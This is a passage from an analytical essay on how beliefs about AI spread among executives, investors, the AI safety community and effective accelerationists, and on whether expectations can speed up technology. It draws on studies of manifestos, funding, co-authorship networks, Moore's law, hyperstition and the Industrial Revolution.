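The participants were also mostly online volunteers, students and members of the public, who had little control over AI. The executives, investors and senior researchers who decide how much computing power to buy or when to release a model may be harder to persuade, since in the nuclear and food chains, as at Harvard, people who knew more changed their minds less. But persuading very few of them could matter a great deal. If a message persuaded only one of 1,000 investors to put a billion dollars into AI, a survey of all 1,000 would find almost no effect on opinion.

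## Tracing beliefs through writings, social networks and funding

Executives and investors seldom take part in experiments, but they publish essays, give interviews and spend money. Researchers have used records of this activity to work out what influential people believe about AI, whom they work with and what they fund. Because their beliefs were not assigned at random, it is much easier to find out where a belief is common than how it spread there.

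### Manifestos, essays and interviews

In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) compared three stories about AI risk by reading one text for each: a problem statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) for existential risk, Andreessen's manifesto for accelerationism, and the research philosophy of Gebru's institute, DAIR, for present harms. All three texts come from prominent sources and resemble manifestos. For each, they noted what future it describes, who wins and loses in that future, how AI fits into the history of technology, and whether people can still change its course.

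MIRI wants international action, including an "off switch", to halt AI development or regulate it strictly. Andreessen wants markets to develop AI with as little regulation as possible. DAIR wants marginalized communities to help shape technology and to be free to refuse it.

Oldenburg and Papyshev also argue that all three stories treat AI's course as predetermined, which narrows the options governments consider. Their own readings count against this, because they find that DAIR does not regard AI as inevitable, and MIRI would hardly propose a halt that it thought impossible. They also do not trace any of the texts into a law. A study they cite, by Onur Bakiner, comes closer to lawmaking by analyzing 302 responses to a draft of the European Union's AI Act. Comparing such responses with the final act could show whose wording lawmakers adopted, but not whether the wording persuaded them.

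In *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, Pérez-Urbina (2025) looked for changes over time, starting with 19 people, mostly heads of leading AI companies and partners in venture capital firms that had invested in OpenAI or Anthropic. A search for their essays, opinion articles and book chapters of at least 750 words, published since 2017, found 32 texts. Pérez-Urbina kept two texts from each of the seven people who had written the most and most often.

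The coding scheme measures excessive trust in technology. Pérez-Urbina marked sentences that express this trust, contradict it or respond to a worry about AI, and gave each type of sentence a weight of one or two. A text's score is its weighted count of trusting sentences per 1,000 words, minus the same count for critical sentences. For example, a 2,000-word essay might call technology the engine of progress in six sentences (weight two) and put efficiency first in four (weight one). Their weighted count is 6 × 2 + 4 × 1 = 16, so they add 16 / 2 = 8 points to the essay's score.

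In 13 of the 14 texts, the writer acknowledged a risk and then justified it, played it down or offered more technology as the remedy. The other text, Andreessen's manifesto, acknowledged no risks. Scores rose between the first and second text for five of the seven writers, and Pérez-Urbina concludes that trust in technology generally increased after ChatGPT launched.

The evidence for that increase is thin. Only two of the writers, Google's Sundar Pichai and the investor Vinod Khosla, have one text from before the launch and one from after it. Both became more enthusiastic. Pérez-Urbina also notes that four of the five texts with the most quasi-religious confidence in technology came after the launch. But so did ten of the 14 texts overall, so we would expect three or four of any five to come after it by chance. Sam Altman's score rose sharply between two texts published about two months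 apart. Pérez-Urbina warns that a writer may simply have adapted to a different audience.

People in rival camps may disagree because they want different things, or because they want the same things but expect different outcomes. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) tried to find out which, using 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, a long interview show that often features AI researchers and executives. Two language models independently broke each guest's opinions about AI into conclusions and premises, including unstated premises, and a third model combined their answers. Two people checked 200 of these chains of reasoning. They found nothing invented, and both accepted 196 without reservation.

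The models sorted the premises into claims about current facts, forecasts, claims about causes, values and definitions. They then paired optimists with pessimists and looked for premises that clashed, separating the root disagreements from those that would disappear if the pair settled a more basic one. These are the results for existential risk, with definitions making up the remainder:

| Type of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
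|---|---|---|
| Causes | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

The AI researcher Yann LeCun, for example, expects superintelligence to emerge gradually and thinks that many well-behaved AIs could restrain a bad one. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy expects AI systems to start modifying themselves and thinks that people would get no second chance. Both consider human extinction unacceptable. Disagreements about jobs also mainly concerned forecasts and causes. Values and definitions seemed to matter more in disagreements about AI companions, but there were too few of those to be sure.

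This supports Brennan's argument that disputes over priorities depend largely on what people expect to happen. However, a single interviewer chose the guests, who may share more values with each other than members of the public do. A sample with more successionists would presumably contain more conflict over values. The analysis also covers only the reasons people give in public, which may not be the ones that convinced them.

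### How AI safety recruited its members

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) studies how one group of believers became a profession. It describes a hypothetical computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence* and follows online debates about AI's future. She decides to spend her career reducing AI's risks and takes a job at a company that builds language models. In her spare time she reads safety papers that other members post on the community's forums.

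Ahmed and colleagues examined four activities that sustain this community: forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and competitions with cash prizes. These activities can reinforce one another. For example, a forecast that human-level AI is close gives a student a reason to change careers, and she can then win money for writing up her first research. Members have since moved into technology companies, universities and policy organizations, taking their ideas with them. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), a proposal for research standards, draws on this study to warn that members risk all thinking alike because they rely heavily on trust and reputation.

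By 2025 the field had the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time workers, 600 of them in technical research, according to the EA Crux Project's *Field Building Analysis*. Since 2020 the technical side had grown by about 21% a year and the rest by about 30%. At those rates, the field gains a net one person a year for every three to five members. Some members have imagined much faster recruitment. *Now what? Why field builders need more skin in the game* describes a "pyramid scheme" argument, in which a newcomer multiplies their impact by bringing in two people like themselves, and the objection that if everyone recruited, nobody would do the research.

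Courses are an important route into AI safety work. Of the people who took a 2022 course from BlueDot, an organization that teaches AI safety online, 37% went on to work in the field full-time, according to the EA Crux Project. Some of them probably planned to do so before they enrolled, so the share the course persuaded is probably lower. The project also estimates that training programs spend $5,000 to $40,000 for each career change. If half of the people who changed careers would have done so anyway, the cost of each change the programs caused is twice as high.

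Recruits may also adopt the conclusions without the arguments. *Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach* warns that people in reading groups may skim the texts, notice that they are confused and still leave believing the conclusion. A group of friends who seem convinced could have this effect even if the argument is sound. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that AI safety researchers, by building their own intellectual world outside universities, escaped some of academia's bad habits but may have lost some of its strengths.

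### How e/acc spread online

Effective accelerationism, which had no courses or career advisers, began in the first months of the Covid pandemic, according to Nadia Asparouhova's account in The New Atlantis, when Beff Jezos and a few other Twitter users held late-night conversations on Twitter Spaces, the site's group audio chats. Many of them worked for large technology companies and were frustrated by their employers' lack of ambition. They used pseudonyms so they could complain without getting into trouble at work.

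Jezos later said in one of these chats that large companies made engineers hate themselves, and that he had thought, "let's make an ideology where the engineers and builders are heroes." This supports Kulveit's theory better than anything in Kulveit's own post, because a founder describes designing a belief to relieve shame. But the belief is accelerationism, not successionism, and the shame Jezos describes came from public hostility to technology companies rather than fear that AI would kill everyone.

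Well-known people then took an interest in e/acc, including Andreessen, the startup investor Garry Tan and the co-founders of two software companies. Some of them added "e/acc" to their online names, where their followers could see it. Newsletters carried the longer arguments, including Jezos and bayeslord's statement of principles and Andreessen's manifesto.

This looks like prestige bias, but the order of events does not prove it. Famous people may have brought in new supporters, or they may have noticed a movement that was already growing. To tell these apart, researchers could check whether, after Tan adopted the label, his followers adopted it faster than similar people who did not follow him.

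It is also hard to say how many supporters there are or who they are. An early Twitter poll, which Asparouhova calls informal, found supporters split about evenly between left and right. RealClearBooks' *Superhuman Fantasies* (2026) instead describes a following among Silicon Valley technologists and the new right. The movement may have shifted to the right, or the poll may have reached an unrepresentative group. An essay in e-flux (2025) suggests that accelerationism in general may have faded along with the online platforms it depended on, but people can still hold accelerationist views after they stop using the label.

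AI safety and e/acc grew differently. A safety course takes weeks, and its students meet the same people repeatedly, which suits a belief that people adopt only after hearing it from several others. Adding "e/acc" to a name takes seconds, so the label could spread quickly among strangers, but using it shows little about what a person will do.

The difference in jobs may matter even more. Someone who wanted to work on preventing extinction once had few employers to choose from, so the community had to create organizations and find donors to pay for them. An accelerationist can act on the belief in almost any job at a technology company. E/acc therefore needed less recruitment to affect AI, but any effect it had is harder to show because most of its supporters would have been building technology anyway.

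The two movements spread in partly similar ways. The safety community also grew through open forums and admired writers, and e/acc began with a handful of people who talked night after night. Both started in small, close groups, where the models of conformity and complex contagion predict that beliefs spread more easily.

### Who pays

The EA Crux Project estimates that philanthropists gave AI safety about $110 million to $130 million in 2024. Open Philanthropy, long the field's largest funder and now called Coefficient Giving, has supported the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places fellows with AI expertise in congressional offices and federal agencies. Critics consider this a way to buy influence, while supporters reply that Congress has few staff who understand the technology.

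Mother Jones reports that accelerationists want technology fortunes reinvested in technology companies instead of given to charity. If so, a count of donations would miss most of the money that supports their aims, because that money appears in company accounts as ordinary investment.

Opponents of strict AI regulation have spent more visibly on elections. Leading the Future, a network of political groups, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including Andreessen's venture capital firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. That is about as much as philanthropists gave to all of AI safety in a year. But the AI industry is divided, and in February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards. These sums are pledges and donations, not what the groups had spent by the November 2026 elections.

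Both sides took an interest in a June 2026 congressional primary in Manhattan, which Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 439* called a "proxy war" between Silicon Valley's AI factions. The blog has many readers in the safety community and urged them to vote for the safety faction's candidate. A network that formed around ideas could therefore supply votes as well as researchers.

Funding is easier to trace than persuasion, but it is also hard to tell what it caused, because donors usually choose people who already agree with them. A grant may let those people work full-time without changing what anyone believes, and an election group may back a candidate who would have opposed regulation anyway. Funding can also make a belief look more popular than it is if donors pay its supporters to write about it and nobody pays the people who disagree.

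### Persuaded by friends, or friends because they agree

Researchers who work on AI safety and those who work on AI ethics mostly collaborate within their own field. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 102,329 papers at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They then mapped who had written papers together. About 83% of collaborations were within safety or within ethics.

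Part of this pattern comes from the method. Roytburg and Miller classified authors by the keywords in their papers, and a joint paper counts toward the classification of everyone who wrote it, so two people who write a safety paper together both look more like safety researchers, whatever they believed before. Roytburg and Miller tested for chance by shuffling the labels at random, but this doesn't correct the problem because shuffling breaks the connection between the labels and the joint papers. They also found that the best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics. With shuffled labels the figure was still 53%, so most of that concentration doesn't depend on which authors are labelled safety or ethics.

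The divide between the two communities is probably still real, and it could have several causes. People may choose co-authors who already share their concerns, co-authors may persuade one another, and the two communities may depend on different employers and funders. In interviews for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), experts described the communities' goals as similar and blamed the distance on a lack of access to each other's people and knowledge. One complained that even at a conference meant for both, "the safety groups have money and presence".

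A network alone cannot show whether beliefs spread between friends, because similar people tend to befriend each other and may form the same beliefs independently. Suppose half of all engineers are cautious and half are bold, and each group befriends only its own members. Suppose also that 60% of the cautious engineers and 10% of the bold ones come to fear AI, and nobody influences anybody else. On average, 53% of a fearful engineer's friends will also be fearful, compared with 25% of the friends of an engineer who is not.

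Knowing who changed their mind first doesn't show whether one person persuaded the other. If two cautious friends both come to fear AI, one will usually do so earlier and appear to have persuaded the other. Researchers who knew which engineers were cautious could solve this problem by studying only those engineers, and would find that 60% feared AI whatever their friends believed. But temperament is hard to measure, as are most other things that draw people together.

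Shalizi and Thomas (2010) argue in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* that researchers generally cannot separate contagion from homophily, the tendency of similar people to form ties, by observing a network unless they have measured the traits that affect both whom people befriend and what they come to believe. In 2008, Ethan Cohen-Cole and Jason Fletcher showed that a common method for detecting contagion can produce false results. When they applied it to data on teenagers, acne, headaches and even height seemed to spread between friends.

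The same doubt applies to the history of e/acc. The engineers in those late-night chats were already frustrated with their employers before they met, which is probably why they enjoyed talking. They may have taken the movement's name and its physics from Jezos, but they could easily have wanted to build faster before that. Campus AI safety groups also attract students who were already worried.

Some studies of other subjects have reduced the problem or avoided it. In 2009 Sinan Aral, Lev Muchnik and Arun Sundararajan studied how a mobile service spread among about 27 million users of an instant-messaging network. They compared users whose friends had adopted the service with very similar ones whose friends had not, and concluded that earlier methods overestimated the influence of friends by 300% to 700%. However, their method can only account for recorded traits.

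Random assignment also controls for traits nobody recorded. Centola's experiment with health forums used it to choose people's contacts. The economist Bruce Sacerdote studied Dartmouth College, which assigned first-year roommates at random. He found in 2001 that roommates affected each other's grades and decisions to join fraternities, but not their choice of major. If choosing a career in AI safety is more like choosing a major than joining a fraternity, friends may influence it less than the community's history suggests.

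None of the studies of AI communities described above used random assignment, but course organizers could introduce it. A safety course with too many applicants could hold a lottery for its last places, and researchers could compare the beliefs and jobs of the winners and losers several years later. This would measure the effect of the whole course, including its readings and contacts with employers. To isolate the effect of classmates, organizers could assign students to discussion groups at random and check whether those placed with more worried classmates became more worried themselves.

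The collapse of the FTX Future Fund offers a similar chance to study the effect of funding. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried put a large sum into AI safety and related causes through the fund. It dissolved that November after his exchange, FTX, went bankrupt for reasons unrelated to its grantees' beliefs about AI. Ahmed and colleagues observe that the community was "still going strong" afterward, but ChatGPT appeared in the same month and drew new attention to the subject, which may have made up for the lost money. Researchers could account for this by comparing people the fund had already paid with similar people whose promised grants never arrived, since both groups experienced ChatGPT's release. If a larger share of the first group still works on AI safety, the money probably helped to keep them there.

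## How an expectation could speed up or slow down a technology

A belief about AI can change how fast the technology develops only if it changes what people do. They may act on a forecast in a way that makes it come true or prevents it from coming true.

### Forecasts that change what happens

Merton (1948), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, tells an invented story about a healthy bank in 1932. A rumor spreads that the bank is insolvent, and depositors line up to withdraw their savings. The lines frighten other depositors, and the bank fails because it cannot repay everyone at once. The people who spread the rumor can then cite the failure as proof that they were right. Merton called this a self-fulfilling prophecy, a belief that is false at first but leads people to act in ways that make it true. Predictions in astronomy do not have this effect, since predicting the return of Halley's comet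 does not change its orbit.

The opposite is a self-defeating prophecy, which Merton called "suicidal". People change their behavior in response to a forecast, which makes it wrong. For example, experts might warn that a new AI model could help terrorists make a weapon. If the company then took precautions that prevented this, the warning might look foolish. The absence of a disaster therefore doesn't show whether the people who feared it were right, because precautions may have prevented it or it might never have happened anyway.

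Merton's definition requires the belief to be false at first, but some forecasts are neither true nor false when people make them. For example, whether AI will reach some milestone by 2035 may depend on how much companies spend before then. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, therefore asks whether a different belief would have led to a different outcome. He also requires that at least some of the people involved mistakenly think their belief simply reflected the facts. British drivers keep to the left because they expect other drivers to, but they know this is why, so Biggs does not count their expectation as a self-fulfilling prophecy.

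Real bank runs were less powerful than the one in Merton's story. Before the United States had federal deposit insurance, runs forced some sound banks to suspend withdrawals, but Biggs finds little evidence that they often made solvent banks fail. Studies of the 1930s, including the Chicago panic of 1932, found that the banks that failed already differed from those that survived. Large depositors knew more about the banks' finances and kept their money in the solvent ones. Well-informed investors could limit the effects of panic or hype about AI in the same way, if they control enough of the money.

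### Promises that become obligations

Sociologists have applied similar ideas to new technology in a field called the sociology of expectations (Borup, Brown and colleagues, *The sociology of expectations in science and technology*, journal editorial, 2006). The central idea is that describing a future in a certain way leads people to act now, for example by investing, in ways that bring it closer (Nerlich, 2017). *A Sociology of Expectations* (Brown and Michael, 2003) argues that this matters most before a product reaches the market, when its developers still need money but nobody can yet show that it is useful.

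Van Lente argues in *Promising technology* (1993) that promises turn into requirements. Imagine that an AI company tells investors its next model will do a week of an engineer's work. The investors pay for a data center, and the company hires staff, announces a release date and signs contracts for electricity. Its managers now have to deliver what was only a hope a year earlier. Rivals hear about the project and start their own to avoid falling behind, which makes the original promise look more credible.

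Governments can commit themselves in this way too. Oldenburg and Papyshev describe a study by Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach of AI policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany. All four governments presented AI as inevitable and disruptive. Bareis and Katzenbach argue that this creates a "lock-in", because investments require returns and people expect governments to keep their promises. The documents can't show whether these promises made AI advance faster.

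An expectation that speeds up a technology at first could also slow it down later, perhaps for longer. Brown, writing about biotechnology, describes cycles of hype and disappointment. If investors fund a promise that fails, the next group of researchers may find it harder to raise money, even for a better idea.

### Moore's law

Moore's law is the best-known example of a forecast that may have fulfilled itself. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chip company Intel, studied the number of components per chip that minimized the cost of each component. From five data points, he predicted that this number would double every year for at least ten years and reach 65,000 by 1975.

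Some historians think Moore's law coordinated the semiconductor industry, and MIT Technology Review's *Great Expectations* calls it "as much a sustaining ideology as an engineering insight". *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020) argues that Moore designed the law to drive innovation, sell chips and beat competitors. Intel could not keep up the pace alone, because other companies developed the materials and manufacturing equipment it needed. Moore and his closest associates therefore promoted the law throughout the industry and established national and international technology roadmaps. A shared schedule is useful because a company may need years to develop a machine that prints finer circuits. If the machine is ready too early, chipmakers may lack the other equipment needed to use it, and if it is late, they may buy from someone else.

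The other view is that Moore's law mostly described what the industry was doing anyway. *Establishing Moore's Law* (Mollick, 2006) shows that people kept revising the law to fit. In 1975 Moore changed the doubling time to about two years, and journalists later preferred 18 months. Mollick measured the density of memory chips sold from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s and found that it doubled about every 26 months. Moore also left the chips of 1965 to 1968, which fell below the line, off his graph because he wanted to show the most complex chips that manufacturers could make economically. Robert Noyce, Intel's other founder, reprinted the graph in 1977 without explaining the omission, which made progress look steadier than it had been. Moore doubted that anyone had planned a business around his 1975 forecast.

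Mollick credits much of the pace to Japanese competition. American companies were late with one generation of memory chips, the 64K, because they tried to use techniques intended for the next generation. Before they had foreign rivals, this would have delayed the whole generation. Instead, Japanese companies improved an older design and reached the market almost two years earlier. By 1983 they controlled three-quarters of the world market for this type of memory. Companies now had to keep pace or lose their customers, whether or not they had heard of Moore's law. Mollick still thinks the law later became self-fulfilling, as companies built their production schedules around it.

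These accounts are compatible because each is strongest for a different period. The 26-month pace began in the late 1970s, before the industry adopted its roadmaps in the 1990s, so the roadmaps cannot have created it. They may have kept the pace from slowing as chips became harder to make. They could also have held back the fastest companies, which had little reason to finish a machine before anyone else was ready to use it. Nobody can check how fast chips would have improved without a shared schedule, since there is no second chip industry to compare with.

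### Hyperstition

Accelerationists use the word "hyperstition" for a fiction that helps bring about what it describes. Nick Land and other members of the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit, a group at the University of Warwick, coined it in the 1990s by combining "hyper" and "superstition". Land's example is cyberspace, a word the novelist William Gibson invented for his science fiction in the 1980s. Land argues that the idea attracted investment that helped make it real.

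Merton described self-fulfilling prophecies as harmful errors, but accelerationists want to create them. A hyperstition also doesn't have to begin as a belief, since nobody thought Gibson's stories were true. Land's example, like Joe Lonsdale's claim that science fiction led to the space age, doesn't show that the fiction caused the technology. Computer networks already existed when Gibson wrote, and engineers might have built the internet just as quickly under another name.

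Biggs suggests that such ideas can still motivate people, who may work harder if they think they are on the winning side. Some theories both predict an outcome and recommend it. Marxists, for example, thought revolution was inevitable and therefore tried to start one. This is illogical, since an inevitable outcome needs no help. Effective accelerationism makes the same combination, because its founders believe that the universe favors growth and that people should help it along.

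Hyperstition applies more literally to chatbots, because they learn from human writing, including stories about AI. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (Shanahan and Singler, 2024) analyzes two long conversations between Murray Shanahan and a version of Claude, one of which Shanahan steered toward hyperstition. Much of what Claude wrote mixed religious imagery, science fiction and older ideas about the singularity. Stories about AI may therefore affect how AI systems talk, but the conversations provide no evidence that these stories affect how quickly the systems improve.

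### When belief decides the outcome

A small model shows when an expectation can fulfill itself. Many investors, each with the same amount of money, decide at the same time whether to fund a new AI technology. If it works, they get back twice what they put in, and if it fails, they get nothing. They therefore invest if the chance of success is above 0.5. More funding makes success more likely:

chance of success = 0.2 + 0.6s

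where s is the share of investors who take part.

- If they all expect nobody to invest, they put the chance at 0.2, and nobody invests.
- If they all expect everyone to invest, they put the chance at 0.8, and everyone invests.

Either expectation would prove correct, even though the technical facts are the same. The dividing line is at s = 0.5, where the chance of success is also 0.5. All investors will take part if they expect 55% of the others to do so, but none will if they expect 45%.

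This differs from an informational cascade, in which people copy earlier investors because their choices seem to reveal how good a project is. In a cascade the project's quality stays the same whatever people do, but here investing improves it. An investor who understands this is also not confused in the way Biggs's definition requires, so people can be stuck in the bad outcome even if they all know the formula.

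Belief has this power only because the required chance, 0.5, lies between 0.2 and 0.8. Different numbers can remove it:

- If the formula is 0.6 + 0.2s, the chance is always above 0.5. Everyone invests, whatever they expect others to do.
- If the formula is 0.2 + 0.2s, the chance never rises above 0.4. Sensible investors stay out even if they expect everyone else to invest.
- If a single investor controls 60% of the money, that investor can raise the chance to 0.56 alone. The others can work this out, so they all invest too.

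In the second case, hype could speed up the technology even though it would be a poor guide to profit. If enthusiasm persuaded everyone to make this bad investment, the chance of success would double from 0.2 to 0.4, although they would probably all lose their money.

Differences among investors can also weaken the effect. Suppose some would accept almost any chance of success, others want near certainty, and the rest are spread evenly in between. If they begin by expecting nobody to invest, the chance of success is 20%, which is enough for 20% of them to invest. Once they expect that share, it rises to 32%, then 39%, and continues toward 50%. If they begin by expecting everyone to invest, the share falls from 80% to 68% to 61%, and also approaches 50%. The first expectation affects investment in the early years but not the level it eventually reaches.

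Beliefs about the size of the reward also matter. If investors think success will pay back four times their money instead of twice, they need only a 25% chance of success, and will invest if they expect about 8% of the others to join them. If they think it will pay back more than five times their money, they will invest even if they expect no one else to. Techno-utopians, who expect enormous benefits from AI, could therefore start funding it long before anyone else was interested, provided they also expected to receive some of those benefits.

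An expectation can defeat itself when each investment lowers other investors' chances of profit. If investors compete for the same customers, each one's chance of making a profit might be 0.8 − 0.6s, where s is the share of investors who invest. If they all expect the others to stay out, they all invest, and if they all expect the others to invest, none of them do, so the forecast is wrong in both cases. Expectations about AI investment are probably partly self-fulfilling and partly self-defeating, because more money improves the technology but also funds more competitors.

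### How beliefs could reach AI development

Investment is only one way in which beliefs could affect the pace of AI. The people whose beliefs matter are different in each case.

Expectations affect funding mainly through the investors and executives who can pay for very large data centers. Ordinary shareholders matter less, unless their enthusiasm raises share prices, making it cheaper for companies to raise money. More spending does not guarantee proportionally faster progress. If chip factories are already running at full capacity, extra money may at first only raise the price of chips.

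Expectations about AI can affect its pace by influencing where students, researchers and engineers choose to work. Someone who leaves physics to work on AI adds to the field, but a move between two AI companies mostly helps one and hurts the other. Fear of AI can also draw people in. A student who wants to make AI safe may take a job at a company that builds it, and some of what she learns could make the company's models more capable.

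Rules depend on what legislators, regulators and judges believe, and on what voters believe if politicians respond to them. Officials who want AI to develop faster can leave companies alone, but they can also help, for example by approving power plants more quickly.

Rivalry depends on what leaders believe about one another. Merton describes two nations that think war is inevitable and build up their weapons in response to each other, which helps to cause the war. Biggs adds that people act on weak evidence when waiting seems much worse than acting by mistake. If a company's leaders think that racing needlessly would cost $1 billion, and that not racing when a rival is would cost $9 billion, they should race if they see more than a 10% chance that the rival is racing. The rival will then have good reason to race too, even if it hadn't planned to.

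An AI company can use customers' payments to fund its next model. If customers believe AI will soon be essential, they may buy it before it is much use to them. But if they expect a far better or cheaper system next year, they may wait, and the company will have less money to build it.

The same belief can lead some people to speed up a technology and others to slow it down. If people think that AI could become powerful enough to take control from humanity, a legislator may want to restrict it, while a general or an investor may want to own it. Audétat (2022), in *Promising Technosciences in the Economy of Attention*, asks why pessimistic stories about AI and disruption have done so well in the media. Part of the answer may be that frightening stories also make the technology seem powerful. The total effect of a belief therefore has to be measured, because it can't be inferred from the belief's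 content.

### Separating the effect of belief from the effect of progress

The effect of an expectation is hard to measure because technical progress can raise both belief and investment. Each successful new model may persuade more people that human-level AI is near, and also earn money that its maker spends on the next one. Belief, spending and capability would then rise together even if belief had no effect on the other two.

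A belief that came before progress may not have caused it. Moore could forecast chips well partly because he knew what his own company was about to release. One of the points on his 1965 graph was a chip still in development. Outsiders would have seen a forecast followed by progress, even though the progress had come first. AI researchers who have seen unreleased models could likewise become more optimistic before the public sees any improvement. Statisticians can try to adjust for this, but they would need to know what insiders knew.

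Researchers can look for truth-independent effects, those a belief has whether or not it is true, in three ways.

Researchers can isolate the effect of a belief by studying beliefs that were false. In 1920 Charles Ponzi promised investors in Boston a 50% return in 45 days, supposedly from trading international postal coupons. The plan was so absurd that he never tried it, and he paid early investors with money from later ones. Investment still quadrupled every month, and about 20,000 people invested in July alone. Since he was not trading coupons, belief in the scheme must have brought in the money.

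But Ponzi produced no technology, so a more useful case would be a government that speeds up a weapons program because it wrongly thinks a rival is ahead. Researchers would also have to check that the belief caused the decision and was not just an excuse for it. Biggs has this doubt about Merton's main example, racial discrimination. White Americans who denied Black children a proper education said they believed Black people were less intelligent, but hatred and fear might have led them to do the same without that belief.

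Another approach is to find an event that changed what people believed without changing the facts. Deposit insurance, which some American states introduced in the 1920s and others didn't, comes close. One study estimated that it halved the number of banks that suspended withdrawals because of runs. Insurance changed depositors' beliefs without making banks' loans any sounder, but it also made deposits safer, so it changed some facts too. For AI, a false news report about a breakthrough would be a better test if companies changed their spending before anyone corrected it. The release of ChatGPT is a worse test than that because it showed companies that millions of people wanted such a product.

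Random assignment is the most convincing way to test whether expectations change outcomes. In a series of experiments, researchers told teachers that certain students, actually chosen at random, had unusual potential. Under the most favorable conditions, 63% of these students later scored above the median of the other students on an IQ test. In another experiment, Matthew Salganik and Duncan Watts reversed the popularity rankings on a music website. Users began to download the songs that falsely appeared popular, but the best songs gradually rose again. Expectations might similarly bring an inferior approach to AI years of funding without keeping it ahead permanently.

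Biggs thinks experiments tend to underestimate the effect of beliefs, because participants often suspect a trick. For example, an early operation for chest pain worked only because patients believed in it, but when researchers performed a fake version, it relieved less pain than enthusiastic surgeons had achieved with the original.

Experiments on individuals can also miss effects that depend on many people changing their expectations. In the investment model, if experimenters persuade 5% of investors that everyone will take part, and the rest still expect nobody to, the chance of success rises only from 0.2 to 0.23. If they persuade everyone, it rises to 0.8. To detect the larger effect, they would have to give the same forecast to every investor in some randomly chosen industries and to none in others. That might be possible with small local industries, but a handful of companies build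 the most advanced AI systems, and they all hear the same forecasts.

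## Evidence from the history of other technologies and of early AI

Beliefs about a technology have sometimes changed quickly enough within a country for historians to look for the consequences. These changes weren't randomly assigned, and other things usually changed at about the same time, so much of the dispute is about what would have happened if beliefs had stayed the same.

### Belief in progress and the Industrial Revolution

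For most of history, inventions brought only short bursts of economic growth. In Britain, the growth that began with the Industrial Revolution (roughly 1760 to 1830) lasted. The economic historian Joel Mokyr, who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, argues that a change in beliefs helped cause this lasting growth. In *A Culture of Growth* (2016), he credits thinkers such as Francis Bacon with spreading the idea that people could understand nature and use what they learned to improve their lives.

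*Sustained economic growth through technological progress* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2025) explains why Mokyr thinks growth needed both knowledge of how nature works and knowledge of how to make things. Medieval craftsmen built windmills and clocks without knowing why they worked, so they soon ran out of ways to improve them. Investors could not tell a promising invention from a perpetual motion machine. Once scholars and craftsmen began to learn from each other, discoveries could lead to better machines, which could raise new questions for science.

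In this account, belief matters partly because it gave scholars a reason to study practical subjects and partly because it weakened resistance to machines. That resistance could be violent. In 1579 the city council of Danzig reportedly had the inventor of a ribbon loom secretly drowned.

Almelhem, Iyigun and colleagues (2026), in *Enlightenment Ideals and Belief in Progress*, looked for this optimism in 264,443 works printed in England between 1500 and 1900. A 2024 draft by Almelhem and colleagues describes how they did it:

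- A program found words that often occur in the same volumes and sorted them into 60 topics. The topics clustered into the languages of science, religion and political economy, and each volume received a score for how much it used each language.
- A second score measured how many words associated with progress a volume contained. The researchers took these words from dictionaries and thesauruses.
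- A third score measured industrial language, using the indexes of a five-volume Victorian handbook of machinery.

Books that combined the language of science with that of political economy became more progress-oriented during the Enlightenment. In the draft, books of pure science stayed roughly neutral. From the eighteenth century, books with more industrial language were also more progress-oriented, especially if they combined science with political economy. This fits Mokyr's account, because the optimism appeared in the kind of book a manufacturer or engineer might read.

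It is less clear that the optimism came before the growth. The draft, which used 173,031 works, dated the optimism of industrial books to the seventeenth century, but the published version dates it to the eighteenth. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences notes that English growth rates had already begun to rise in the late seventeenth century. If the later date is right, some of these writers may have been hopeful because they could see life improving.

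Almelhem and colleagues acknowledge that the change in language could have other causes, such as scientific discoveries, the growth of universities or a change in who wrote books. They rely on Mokyr's historical work to argue that belief in progress helped cause industrialization. Their data cover only England. France was the center of the Enlightenment but industrialized later, so a similar study of French books could show whether optimism was common where growth did not follow.

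The historian Peer Vries admires Mokyr's book but raises a related problem. Vries (2017) points out in *A Market for Ideas?* that parts of Italy and central Europe took part in the Enlightenment without early economic growth, and that many of the craftsmen behind the first industrial inventions had no link to the Enlightenment. He thinks Enlightenment ideas influenced no more than 10% to 15% of Britain's population. That could still have been enough if the right people were among them.

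The economist Robert Allen's explanation does not require a change in belief. British labor was expensive and British coal was cheap, so it paid to replace workers with coal-burning machines. Suppose a machine burns £10 of coal a week and does the work of 20 people. It saves money only if each of them earns more than £0.50 a week. A French manufacturer who paid lower wages and more for coal could have been just as optimistic and still had no use for the machine. Mokyr replies that the British also made advances in brewing, glassmaking, watchmaking and many other trades, where labor and fuel costs mattered in different ways.

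Koschnick (2025), in *Did a feedback mechanism between propositional and prescriptive knowledge create modern growth?*, tested the part of Mokyr's theory that concerns knowledge. He used about 300,000 English book titles and short patent descriptions from 1600 to 1800. (Titles then were often as long as a short abstract.) A language model trained on historical text compared them with earlier and later work, to estimate how innovative each one was and how much it drew on other fields. Koschnick then estimated

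β = percentage change in innovativeness / percentage change in borrowing

for theoretical work that borrowed from practical work, and the reverse. If β is 0.1, a title that borrows 10% more is about 1% more innovative. The relationship was neutral or negative in the early seventeenth century and became positive around 1740, roughly when Mokyr's theory predicts. Borrowing from unrelated fields such as poetry and drama showed no such pattern.

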